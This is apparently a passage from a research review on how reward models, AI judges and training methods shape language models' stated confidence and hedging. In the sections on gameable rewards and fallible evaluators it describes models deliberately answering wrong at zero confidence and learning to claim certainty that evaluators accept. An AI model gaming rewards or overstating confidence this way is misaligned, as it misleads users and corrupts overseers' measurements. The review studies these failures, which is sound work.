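Fein and colleagues could remove most of this bias without retraining the models. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, a vector, and calculates the score from it. The researchers averaged the vectors of many hedged answers, averaged those of the same answers without hedges, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction $p$ that represents hedging. For each new answer with vector $h$, they then took out the part that lies along that direction:

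$$h' = h - (p\cdot h)\,p$$

Here $p$ has length 1, and the model calculates its score from $h'$. The table shows the effect on each model. The accuracy figures are averages over the four sets of questions.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beat the plain one on MMLU, before / after | Accuracy lost when the right answer had a hedge, before / after (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 38% / 49% | 9.4 / −3.6 |
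| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 3% / 83% | 30.6 / −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 6% / 70% | 23.1 / 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 28% / 80% | 22.6 / 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 2% / 47% | 27.1 / 0.8 |

After the change, the models' preferences depended more on whether they answered the question correctly. Skywork-Llama-8B now favoured the plain version of a correct MMLU answer 65% of the time on questions it got right and 34% of the time on those it got wrong. Average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%, so the models apparently did not need the hedging direction.

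The reward models' response to stated confidence was harder to fix. Fein and colleagues also attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and removed the directions for those labels. This raised the correlation between the preferred label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. In Skywork-Llama-8B, those directions seem to have carried information about which answers were right. Removing half as much left that model's correlation intact. They didn't train any language models with the repaired reward models, so the effect on a finished model's wording is unknown.

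### AI judges

Developers also ask language models to judge answers directly, which is cheaper than hiring people. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* tested five such judges, all since replaced by newer models. Most marked hedged answers down, even with a reference answer to compare against. OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of one set of correct answers without hedges and 73.7% with them. GPT-4-turbo, by contrast, accepted slightly more of the answers when they were hedged.

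Hedging could also reverse a comparison between models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat those of the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers. A developer relying on the second result would choose the weaker model because its answers sounded more confident.

Larger judges were generally less sensitive to hedges. Grading instructions can also specify what a judge should reward. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a grading prompt that gives the lowest score to a confident, entirely wrong answer and a higher score to the same answer with a hedge. A judge can follow such a prompt only if it can recognize that the answer is wrong.

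### Models after preference training

A language model can be overconfident in the probabilities it assigns to possible answers or in the words it uses. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) gives the example of a model that assigns its answer a 60% chance of being right but writes, "Thomas Newcomen invented the first practical steam engine in 1712." Even if the answers it assigns that probability are right 60% of the time, a reader would take the statement as certain. The distinction resembles the one between the confidence people feel and the confidence they express.

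The best-known evidence on models' probabilities is OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites for the finding that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even when they improve accuracy. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of one small model. The base model and the version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than the version that was also trained on preferences with DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found the worst calibration in models trained with DPO.

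There is a theoretical reason to expect preference training to worsen calibration even if raters don't care about confidence. Next-word prediction trains a model with a proper scoring rule, so the model does best by assigning each word its true probability. Preference training instead rewards the model for concentrating on the highest-scoring answer, which can push probabilities towards 0 and 1. The loss of calibration in GPT-4's probabilities is therefore weak evidence about whether raters prefer confidence.

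Changes in wording are more relevant. Zhou and colleagues asked several versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 to express their confidence. Before RLHF, the models used more hedges than expressions of certainty. After it, they used more expressions of certainty than hedges. Leng and colleagues asked two pairs of models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The versions without preference training gave a wide range of ratings, while those with it gave mostly high ones.

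Leng and colleagues then trained their own models, which let them change the reward model and keep the rest the same. They started with a fine-tuned version of Llama3-8B, a small model from Meta, and trained it in three ways. The first was ordinary preference training, in which no prompt asked for a confidence rating, so the reward model had none to score. In the second, some prompts did ask for one. The third used the same prompts as the second, but with a reward model corrected to favour high ratings on good answers and low ratings on bad ones.

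The table gives the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by confidence. Lower is better. An advisor like Bill, who says he is 95% sure and is right 70% of the time, would score 0.25.

| Test questions | Before preference training | Ordinary training | Ordinary reward model scores confidence | Corrected reward model scores confidence |
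|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Common sense | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Popular misconceptions | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| School mathematics | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Counting objects | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Ordinary training reduced this model's calibration error on four of the six sets, partly because its answers became more accurate, although Leng and colleagues write that such training made calibration worse. For Mistral-7B, another small model, the error rose slightly on most sets. The harm was clearer when the ordinary reward model scored confidence ratings. The error was higher than before preference training on five of the six sets, and on the science questions the ratings almost stopped distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. With the corrected reward model, the error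 fell below its starting point on all six.

These results are good evidence that how a reward model scores confidence affects how sure the trained model says it is. They also suggest that a biased reward model does the most damage when it scores expressions of confidence during training. Outsiders can't easily tell how often that happens in commercial training.

Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tried to produce overconfidence by training Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, to agree with planted wrong answers. The model received a reward of 1 for agreeing and a penalty of 1 for contradicting the planted answer. Words that expressed certainty earned up to 0.5 more, and hedging earned 0.2. On 1,000 exam questions, the expected calibration error was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 after neutral fine-tuning on correct answers, and 0.103 after the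 sycophancy training. The 0.006 increase over the original model could easily be chance (p = 0.38).

The change was too small to call a "collapse", but the experiment was also a weak test. Training was short, and before it began the model already tended to correct the planted answers rather than agree with them. The reward included a bonus for hedging as well as for certainty. Sahoo measured the probabilities the model assigned to multiple-choice options, but the bonus depended on wording, so the model could have learned to write "definitely" far more often without any change in those probabilities.

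### How current models word their mistakes

In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), Sadi, Tasin and colleagues examined how five recent open-weight models worded their answers when the prompt didn't mention confidence. They asked 142 factual questions in two forms, one clear and one that left out the person or thing the question was about. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

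The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on about a third of the incomplete questions. When they did answer, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the clear questions. Across both types of question, 75.3% of wrong answers included no hedge, ranging from 61% for Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super.

Only 2.1% of these wrong answers used words such as "definitely", and most of the others were plain or mildly qualified statements. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that raters and reward models favour plain wording over both hedges and strong expressions of certainty. Plain wording can still mislead, because people rely on a model's plain answers about as readily as on its confident ones.

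The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so a hedge did carry some information. A hedged answer was wrong 64.0% of the time, and an unhedged one 40.2%. To measure how well the wording separated right answers from wrong ones, Sadi and colleagues used the AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer sounds less sure than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means the wording is useless and 1 means it separates them perfectly. Counting only whether an answer had a hedge gives

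$$\frac{1 + 0.247 - 0.111}{2} \approx 0.57$$

The score was 0.56 when strong expressions of certainty were added as a third level. In the terms used for human advisors, the models' wording had very little resolution, meaning that it barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

Half of the questions were incomplete by design, so the error rates would be lower in ordinary use. But the models hedged only a minority of their wrong answers, whether the questions were clear (22.3%) or incomplete (27.3%). The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may also have discouraged hedging. Sadi and colleagues didn't test earlier versions of the same models, so their results can't show which stage of training produced the unhedged wording.

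### Other explanations for overconfident models

DeVilling argues that models state fabrications confidently because RLHF rewards satisfying users over being right, but preference training is only one possible cause. Developers also grade models on questions with definite answers, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing. This could explain why Sadi and colleagues' models answered so many questions they should have queried. It explains the lack of hedging less well, because a grader who looks only at the answer gives "Canberra" and "I think it's Canberra" the same mark.

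Models may also have learned from human text to state answers without hedges. Textbooks and encyclopedias state most facts that way, and only about one in twenty answers in Zhou and colleagues' preference data contained a hedge. Human text doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because base models hedged more than models with preference training in Zhou and colleagues' comparison. But the prompts in that comparison asked for expressions of confidence, so human text could still explain why models seldom hedge when prompts don't ask for such expressions.

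The conversational format may also contribute. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites evidence that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

The hardest explanation to rule out is that raters are often right to dislike hedges. A hedge on every answer is no more useful than Ann's 70% on every forecast, and it takes longer to read. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) instructs raters to judge how well the wording conveys uncertainty and says that answers should avoid formulaic hedging. Raters may also object to hesitation more than to uncertainty. Fein and colleagues tested almost the same hedge that hurt Gaertig and Simmons's advisors, whose listeners did not object to "There is a 57% chance". A reward model that penalises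 "I'm not entirely sure" might not penalise a stated probability, although Leng and colleagues' results with confidence ratings suggest that it would give higher scores to high probabilities.

Hedges are most useful when they mark answers that are likely to be wrong. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges only where an AI partner was wrong. People then accepted 34% of its errors instead of 59%, and their acceptance of its correct contributions did not change significantly. When the system placed hedges according to its own uncertainty, 13 of the 42 hedges fell on correct contributions, and the hedges did not significantly affect what people accepted.

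Poorly placed hedges could also sustain the bias. If the models that supply preference data hedge mainly when their answers are bad, raters will reject hedged answers because they are bad, but the reward model may learn to penalise hedging itself. It would then give a better-calibrated model lower scores for hedging appropriately.

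## Training AI systems to state calibrated confidence

Developers can keep raters' preference for confident wording out of training by using questions whose answers a computer can check, such as maths problems. They call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and commonly use it to train models that reason at length before answering. In its simplest form, the model receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Confident wording then earns no extra reward, but the model can still become overconfident because guessing never lowers its reward.

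### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students taking an exam that gives no marks for a blank. A guess with a chance $p$ of being right scores $p$ on average, and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is the better strategy however small $p$ is. Backus and Little's expert was in much the same position, since a wrong guess left him no worse off than admitting he didn't know. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

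Developers also compare finished models on tests graded this way. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give it some credit, but possibly less than for a passable answer containing made-up facts. A model that sometimes answers "I don't know" will therefore rank below an otherwise identical one that always guesses.

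Kalai and colleagues propose a remedy that some school exams already use, which is to take marks off for wrong answers. If an error costs $k$ points, answering earns $p - k(1-p)$ on average. This beats the 0 for "I don't know" only when

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 point and declining to answer earns 0, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer to 3 points raises that threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 points raises it to 90%.

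"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that the instructions for each question state the confidence threshold for answering, which depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. One model can then be best at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers. If the penalty is secret, a model that guesses more will do better on some tests and one that abstains more will do better on others, and developers will argue about which penalty is fair. The paper also recommends including the penalties in the main benchmarks, because a separate test for made-up answers would do little while the better-known tests still rewarded guessing.

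### Training with a penalty for errors

Telling a model about the penalty for wrong answers doesn't seem to be enough to make it decline questions it may get wrong. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 leading models of the time questions in school maths, medicine and science, and warned them of penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically declined less than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong. With a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and gets 10% wrong averages about −9 points per question, while one that never answers scores 0.

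Mohamadi and colleagues therefore built the penalty into training, a method they call reinforced hesitation. The reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-k$ for a wrong answer. They first trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. Without a penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never declined to answer. With penalties of 1 to 5, errors fell below 2%. The model declined 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones, so it had learned to distinguish them to some extent.

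Large penalties for wrong answers can discourage a model from answering at all. With a penalty of 20, the model stopped answering altogether. With a penalty of 10, it declined 97% of the easy puzzles at one point in training, but later declined only about 10%. A plausible explanation is that a model makes many mistakes early in training, when declining to answer is the quickest way to avoid a heavy penalty. If it then never answers, training provides no signal that its answers would now be better.

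They also trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on competition maths problems. The last two columns of the table show what each version would score per 100 questions with a penalty of 1 or 10 points per error.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score if errors cost 1 | Score if errors cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6% | 81 | 25 |
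| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34% | 60 | 35 |

The small penalty seems worthwhile, since it removed nearly half of the errors and lowered the share of right answers by only one percentage point. The large penalty removed about three quarters of the errors but also more than a quarter of the right answers, so it is worthwhile only if errors are very harmful.

Each version in the table is best at the penalty it trained on, or close to it. Kalai and colleagues hoped for a single model that would adjust to any threshold stated in its instructions. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one by varying the penalty and stating it in the prompt. The model became only slightly more cautious as the stated penalty rose, and it did not match the versions trained on a single penalty.

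A user who gets an answer from a model trained with a penalty of 1 can infer only that the model was probably more than 50% sure. The user can't tell whether the model was nearly certain or just above 50% unless it states a number.

### Rewarding an accurate statement of confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give both an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

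$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score of a single claim. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - \left[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\right]$$

The expression in brackets equals $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, by the same algebra that splits the Brier score. Since $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, the expected reward simplifies to

$$p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, the probability that its answer is right. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Suppose its best answer has a 60% chance of being right. Stating 60% gives an expected reward of 0.36, while stating 95% gives about 0.24. Choosing an answer with only a 30% chance and stating 30% gives 0.09.

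The reward for being right is essential. Without it, an answer with probability $p$ of being correct has an expected reward of at most $-p(1-p)$, which is −0.24 when $p$ is 60%. A model could earn 0, the highest possible score, by giving useless but perfectly calibrated answers, such as naming Paris as the capital of Australia with 0% confidence.

### Which rewards a model can game

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out when a model can gain by being wrong on purpose. It considers rewards under which honest confidence is best and a confident right answer earns more than a hesitant one. The model can't gain from deliberate errors under such a reward if, at zero confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR only just meets this condition, because both earn 0.

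A developer who cares a lot about calibration might double the weight on the squared error. At zero confidence, a right answer would then earn −1 and a wrong answer 0, so the reward fails the test. The best expected reward for a genuine attempt becomes $2p^2 - p$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below 0.5, so on those questions the model does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

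Tan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 (3B), with several rewards on questions about a set of short passages. They had removed some of the passages, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The table shows the model's accuracy after training.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right answers minus squared error (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
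| Right answers minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Squared error only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Doubling the weight cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts. By the end of training, models trained with unsafe rewards sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The loss of accuracy varied widely between subjects. Doubling the weight did no harm on one set of maths problems but reduced accuracy to almost zero on another.

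Tan and colleagues also proved that the safe rewards are closely related to Kalai and colleagues' exam. Suppose the examiner picks the threshold at random after the model has stated its confidence, and the answer counts only if the confidence is above the threshold. A model that overstates its confidence risks heavy penalties at high thresholds, while one that understates it loses marks at low thresholds. The RLCR reward equals the average score on such an exam when the threshold $t$ has density $2(1-t)$, which makes low thresholds more likely than high ones.

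### Results for accuracy and calibration

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions with some of the relevant passages missing. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, science, maths and common sense. The table compares the results with those from ordinary right-or-wrong training and from an alternative that needs more computing power, in which a second model learns to predict whether the first one's answers are right.

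| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests | AUROC, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right or wrong, plus a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

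RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. It also improved resolution, raising the AUROC to 0.69, while ordinary training left it at 0.50, no better than chance. This comparison somewhat overstates RLCR's advantage, because the ordinary model had never practised stating its confidence. RLCR also did slightly better than the second model, which is a stronger baseline.

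The reward reduced calibration error more than the instructions did. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered the error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without this analysis.

The average gap of 0.21 between confidence and accuracy on unfamiliar questions is still large. RLCR models can also give inconsistent confidence levels. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same unfamiliar question, the confidence levels for the different answers often added up to more than 100%, although only one answer could be right.

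In theory RLCR does not reduce accuracy, but in practice it sometimes does. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) compared it with ordinary training on six sets of maths problems, including hard competition papers. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was 54.8% with RLCR and 56.9% with ordinary training, while a version of Llama-8B scored 52.1% and 59.5% respectively. The proof applies to a model that has fully learned to maximise the reward, and a small model with limited training may not reach that point. Lee and Lee recovered much of the lost accuracy by having the model also rate its confidence in its reasoning, and by penalising high ratings for reasoning that led to a wrong answer.

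Training a model to state its confidence as a number also doesn't replace training it for a particular error penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues compared their models, trained with reinforced hesitation, with an RLCR-style model on maths problems. The two approaches did equally well when errors carried no penalty, but reinforced hesitation scored higher when errors were penalised, especially when the penalty was large.

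Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended RLCR so that a model gives several answers at once, each with its own confidence. A doctor told "tuberculosis, 40%" would probably also want to know the other possibilities, and their model might add pneumonia and bronchitis at 30% each. On a set of medical cases, it listed more correct diagnoses than an RLCR model that answered three separate times. But its first diagnosis was correct less often, at 43% compared with 55%.

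### Models that start out sure of everything

In this kind of training, a model tries several responses to each question and becomes more likely to produce the ones that receive higher rewards. It can't learn the benefits of a confidence level it never tries. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that this is a serious obstacle. They asked three recent models for their confidence in answers to maths problems, and fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, even though many of the answers were wrong.

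Training one of these models, Qwen3-8B, with RLCR lowered its calibration error but did not raise its AUROC. The model had shifted among a few high confidence values until its average confidence was closer to its average accuracy, but it hadn't learned to give its wrong answers lower confidence than its right ones. On a harder set of maths problems, its accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, but its confidence was only 9.7% lower. The internists' confidence also barely fell when their cases became much harder.

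Damani and colleagues' model did improve its resolution, perhaps because some of their questions were missing a passage needed for the answer. A missing passage is easier to notice than a mistake in a long calculation, which may look just like a correct step.

To fix this, Wang and colleagues widen the model's range of stated confidence before the reward-based training begins. They have the model answer each question 50 times, then set a target confidence for each response halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 100% if the response is right, or 0% if it is wrong. If the model gets a question right 30 times out of 50, the target is 80% for its right answers and 30% for its wrong ones. They then fine-tune the model on equal numbers of examples at every level of confidence. The model learns to state confidence from all of these examples but learns reasoning only from the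 correct ones, so it isn't trained to repeat its mistakes.

With this preparation, five different methods of confidence training produced better calibration and better resolution across 16 benchmarks, with similar accuracy.

### When the evaluator can be wrong

All of these rewards depend on a person or program having the right answer. If an evaluator decides what counts as right, $p$ in the derivation becomes $a$, the chance that she accepts the answer. The expected reward is then $a^2 - (q-a)^2$, and the best confidence to state is $a$.

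Suppose 70% of a model's answers are right, and an evaluator accepts all of these and two thirds of the wrong ones. She accepts 90% of the answers in total, so the model learns to state 90% confidence. If the developer also uses her verdicts to measure calibration, it will look perfect, but the confidence users see will be 20 percentage points too high.

Training also teaches the model to give answers the evaluator is likely to accept, even if they are less likely to be right. An answer that is right 70% of the time and that the evaluator accepts 80% of the time earns a reward of 0.64, while a more plausible-sounding answer that is right only 50% of the time but that the evaluator accepts 95% of the time earns 0.90.

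The problem gets worse if the evaluator misses more errors when the model sounds sure, as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers did with assertive answers. In the first example, the model earns 0.81 by saying 90%. If the evaluator misses 70% of the wrong answers when the model claims certainty, instead of two thirds, claiming certainty earns 0.82. A very slight bias toward confident answers is therefore enough to make claiming certainty the best policy under a rule designed to reward honesty.

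Automatic grading has errors too. Damani and colleagues counted an answer to their passage questions as right only if it matched the reference answer exactly. A correct answer in different words would fail, so a model trained this way learns to estimate the chance of a match, which may be lower than the chance of being right. Four of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined use a language model for grading, and Kalai and colleagues warn that such a grader may occasionally accept a wrong bluff. Tan and colleagues list grading errors as a limitation of their own method, since these can affect the model's confidence.

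A developer can try to avoid the problem by training only on questions with reliable answers and hoping that the calibration carries over to other questions. Results on unfamiliar tests suggest that it partly does. But those tests also had known answers, which were needed to score them. The question of whether to settle a lawsuit is less like a maths problem than anything on those tests, and the user who asks it may never find out whether the advice was right.

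### What listeners do with calibrated wording

Even well-calibrated confidence helps only if people use it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reports an experiment on hedging an AI partner's errors, in which 210 people judged recordings of a human directing the AI in a puzzle. The human described a piece, and the AI (GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025) picked one from 24 similar pieces that the human couldn't see. Participants decided whether to accept each choice. They read the AI's original message, a version that also described the chosen piece, or a version that added occasional hedges to the description. Another group read the original message but could see the AI's board.

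| What participants had to go on | Accepted right choices | Accepted wrong choices |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message with a description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong choices | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

Participants who saw the original message couldn't tell right choices from wrong ones at all. Those who saw hedges only on wrong choices judged about as well as people who could see the board.

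The AI's own uncertainty was a much poorer guide to where the hedges belonged. Of the hedges it produced, 69% fell on wrong choices, only slightly better than random placement, since 64% of all the choices were wrong. People took the hedges seriously, so misplaced ones made them reject good work. Acceptance of right choices dropped from 87% to 49% when they were hedged. Acceptance of wrong choices went from 57% to 41%, a difference that could be chance.

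These results favour resolution over calibration as the goal of training. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reach the same view by estimating how many right answers a model must withhold to avoid giving wrong ones. They simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its errors to 5% by declining doubtful questions, it would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, about the best in the studies they reviewed, it would still withhold about 28%.

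Yona and colleagues conclude that models should give answers they are unsure of, but hedge them. They argue that people trust a doctor because she reliably separates diagnoses from hypotheses, not because she knows everything. They want a model's wording to match its "intrinsic" uncertainty, meaning how likely it is to give a conflicting answer if asked again, and call this faithful uncertainty. A developer can measure it without knowing the right answer, by asking the same question many times. But a model that wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia every time would count as faithful if it did so with complete confidence.

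*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) trains a model to attach a confidence score to each sentence it writes. The reward is higher when the scores match how consistently the model makes the same claims across several attempts. Among the better responses, training gives extra weight to those for which the model also correctly predicted how well its scores would match. The reward also includes accuracy and ordinary calibration, so the method still needs some questions with known answers. Another language model then rewrites the answer, replacing the scores with suitable hedges.

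Human judges preferred the resulting hedges to those of the strongest competing method in 96% of comparisons on average. They considered how varied, natural, helpful and suited to the context the hedges were. This is good evidence that hedging needn't be clumsy, but it doesn't show that people would choose a hedged answer over a plain one, because the judges were comparing ways of expressing uncertainty.

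Readers interpret the same hedge differently, so *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) represents each hedge by a range of probabilities, which is wide if readers disagree about the hedge's meaning. The system corrects a model's confidence using the model's past accuracy, looks up hedges with a similar range and rewrites the answer to include them. This reduced calibration error by up to 58% on familiar kinds of questions. But the ranges came from language models' interpretations of the hedges, and people may interpret them differently, as Rathi and colleagues' bilingual participants did in English and Japanese.

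Developers have some reason to think users want decisive answers. Hosking and colleagues' raters disliked refusals more than factual errors, and Yona and colleagues observe that developers are often unwilling to give up right answers to avoid wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues, who favour admitting uncertainty, concede that exact probabilities can sound absurd, as in "I'm 1/365 certain" of someone's birthday. But Gaertig and Simmons found that people accept uncertain advice from an advisor who doesn't sound hesitant.

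Users who want decisive answers and users who want honest ones may also want much the same thing. A model with good resolution could answer plainly when it is very likely to be right and hedge only when it isn't. Most of its answers to easy questions would then be short and direct, and users could rely on the plain wording because the model would hedge if it were unsure.
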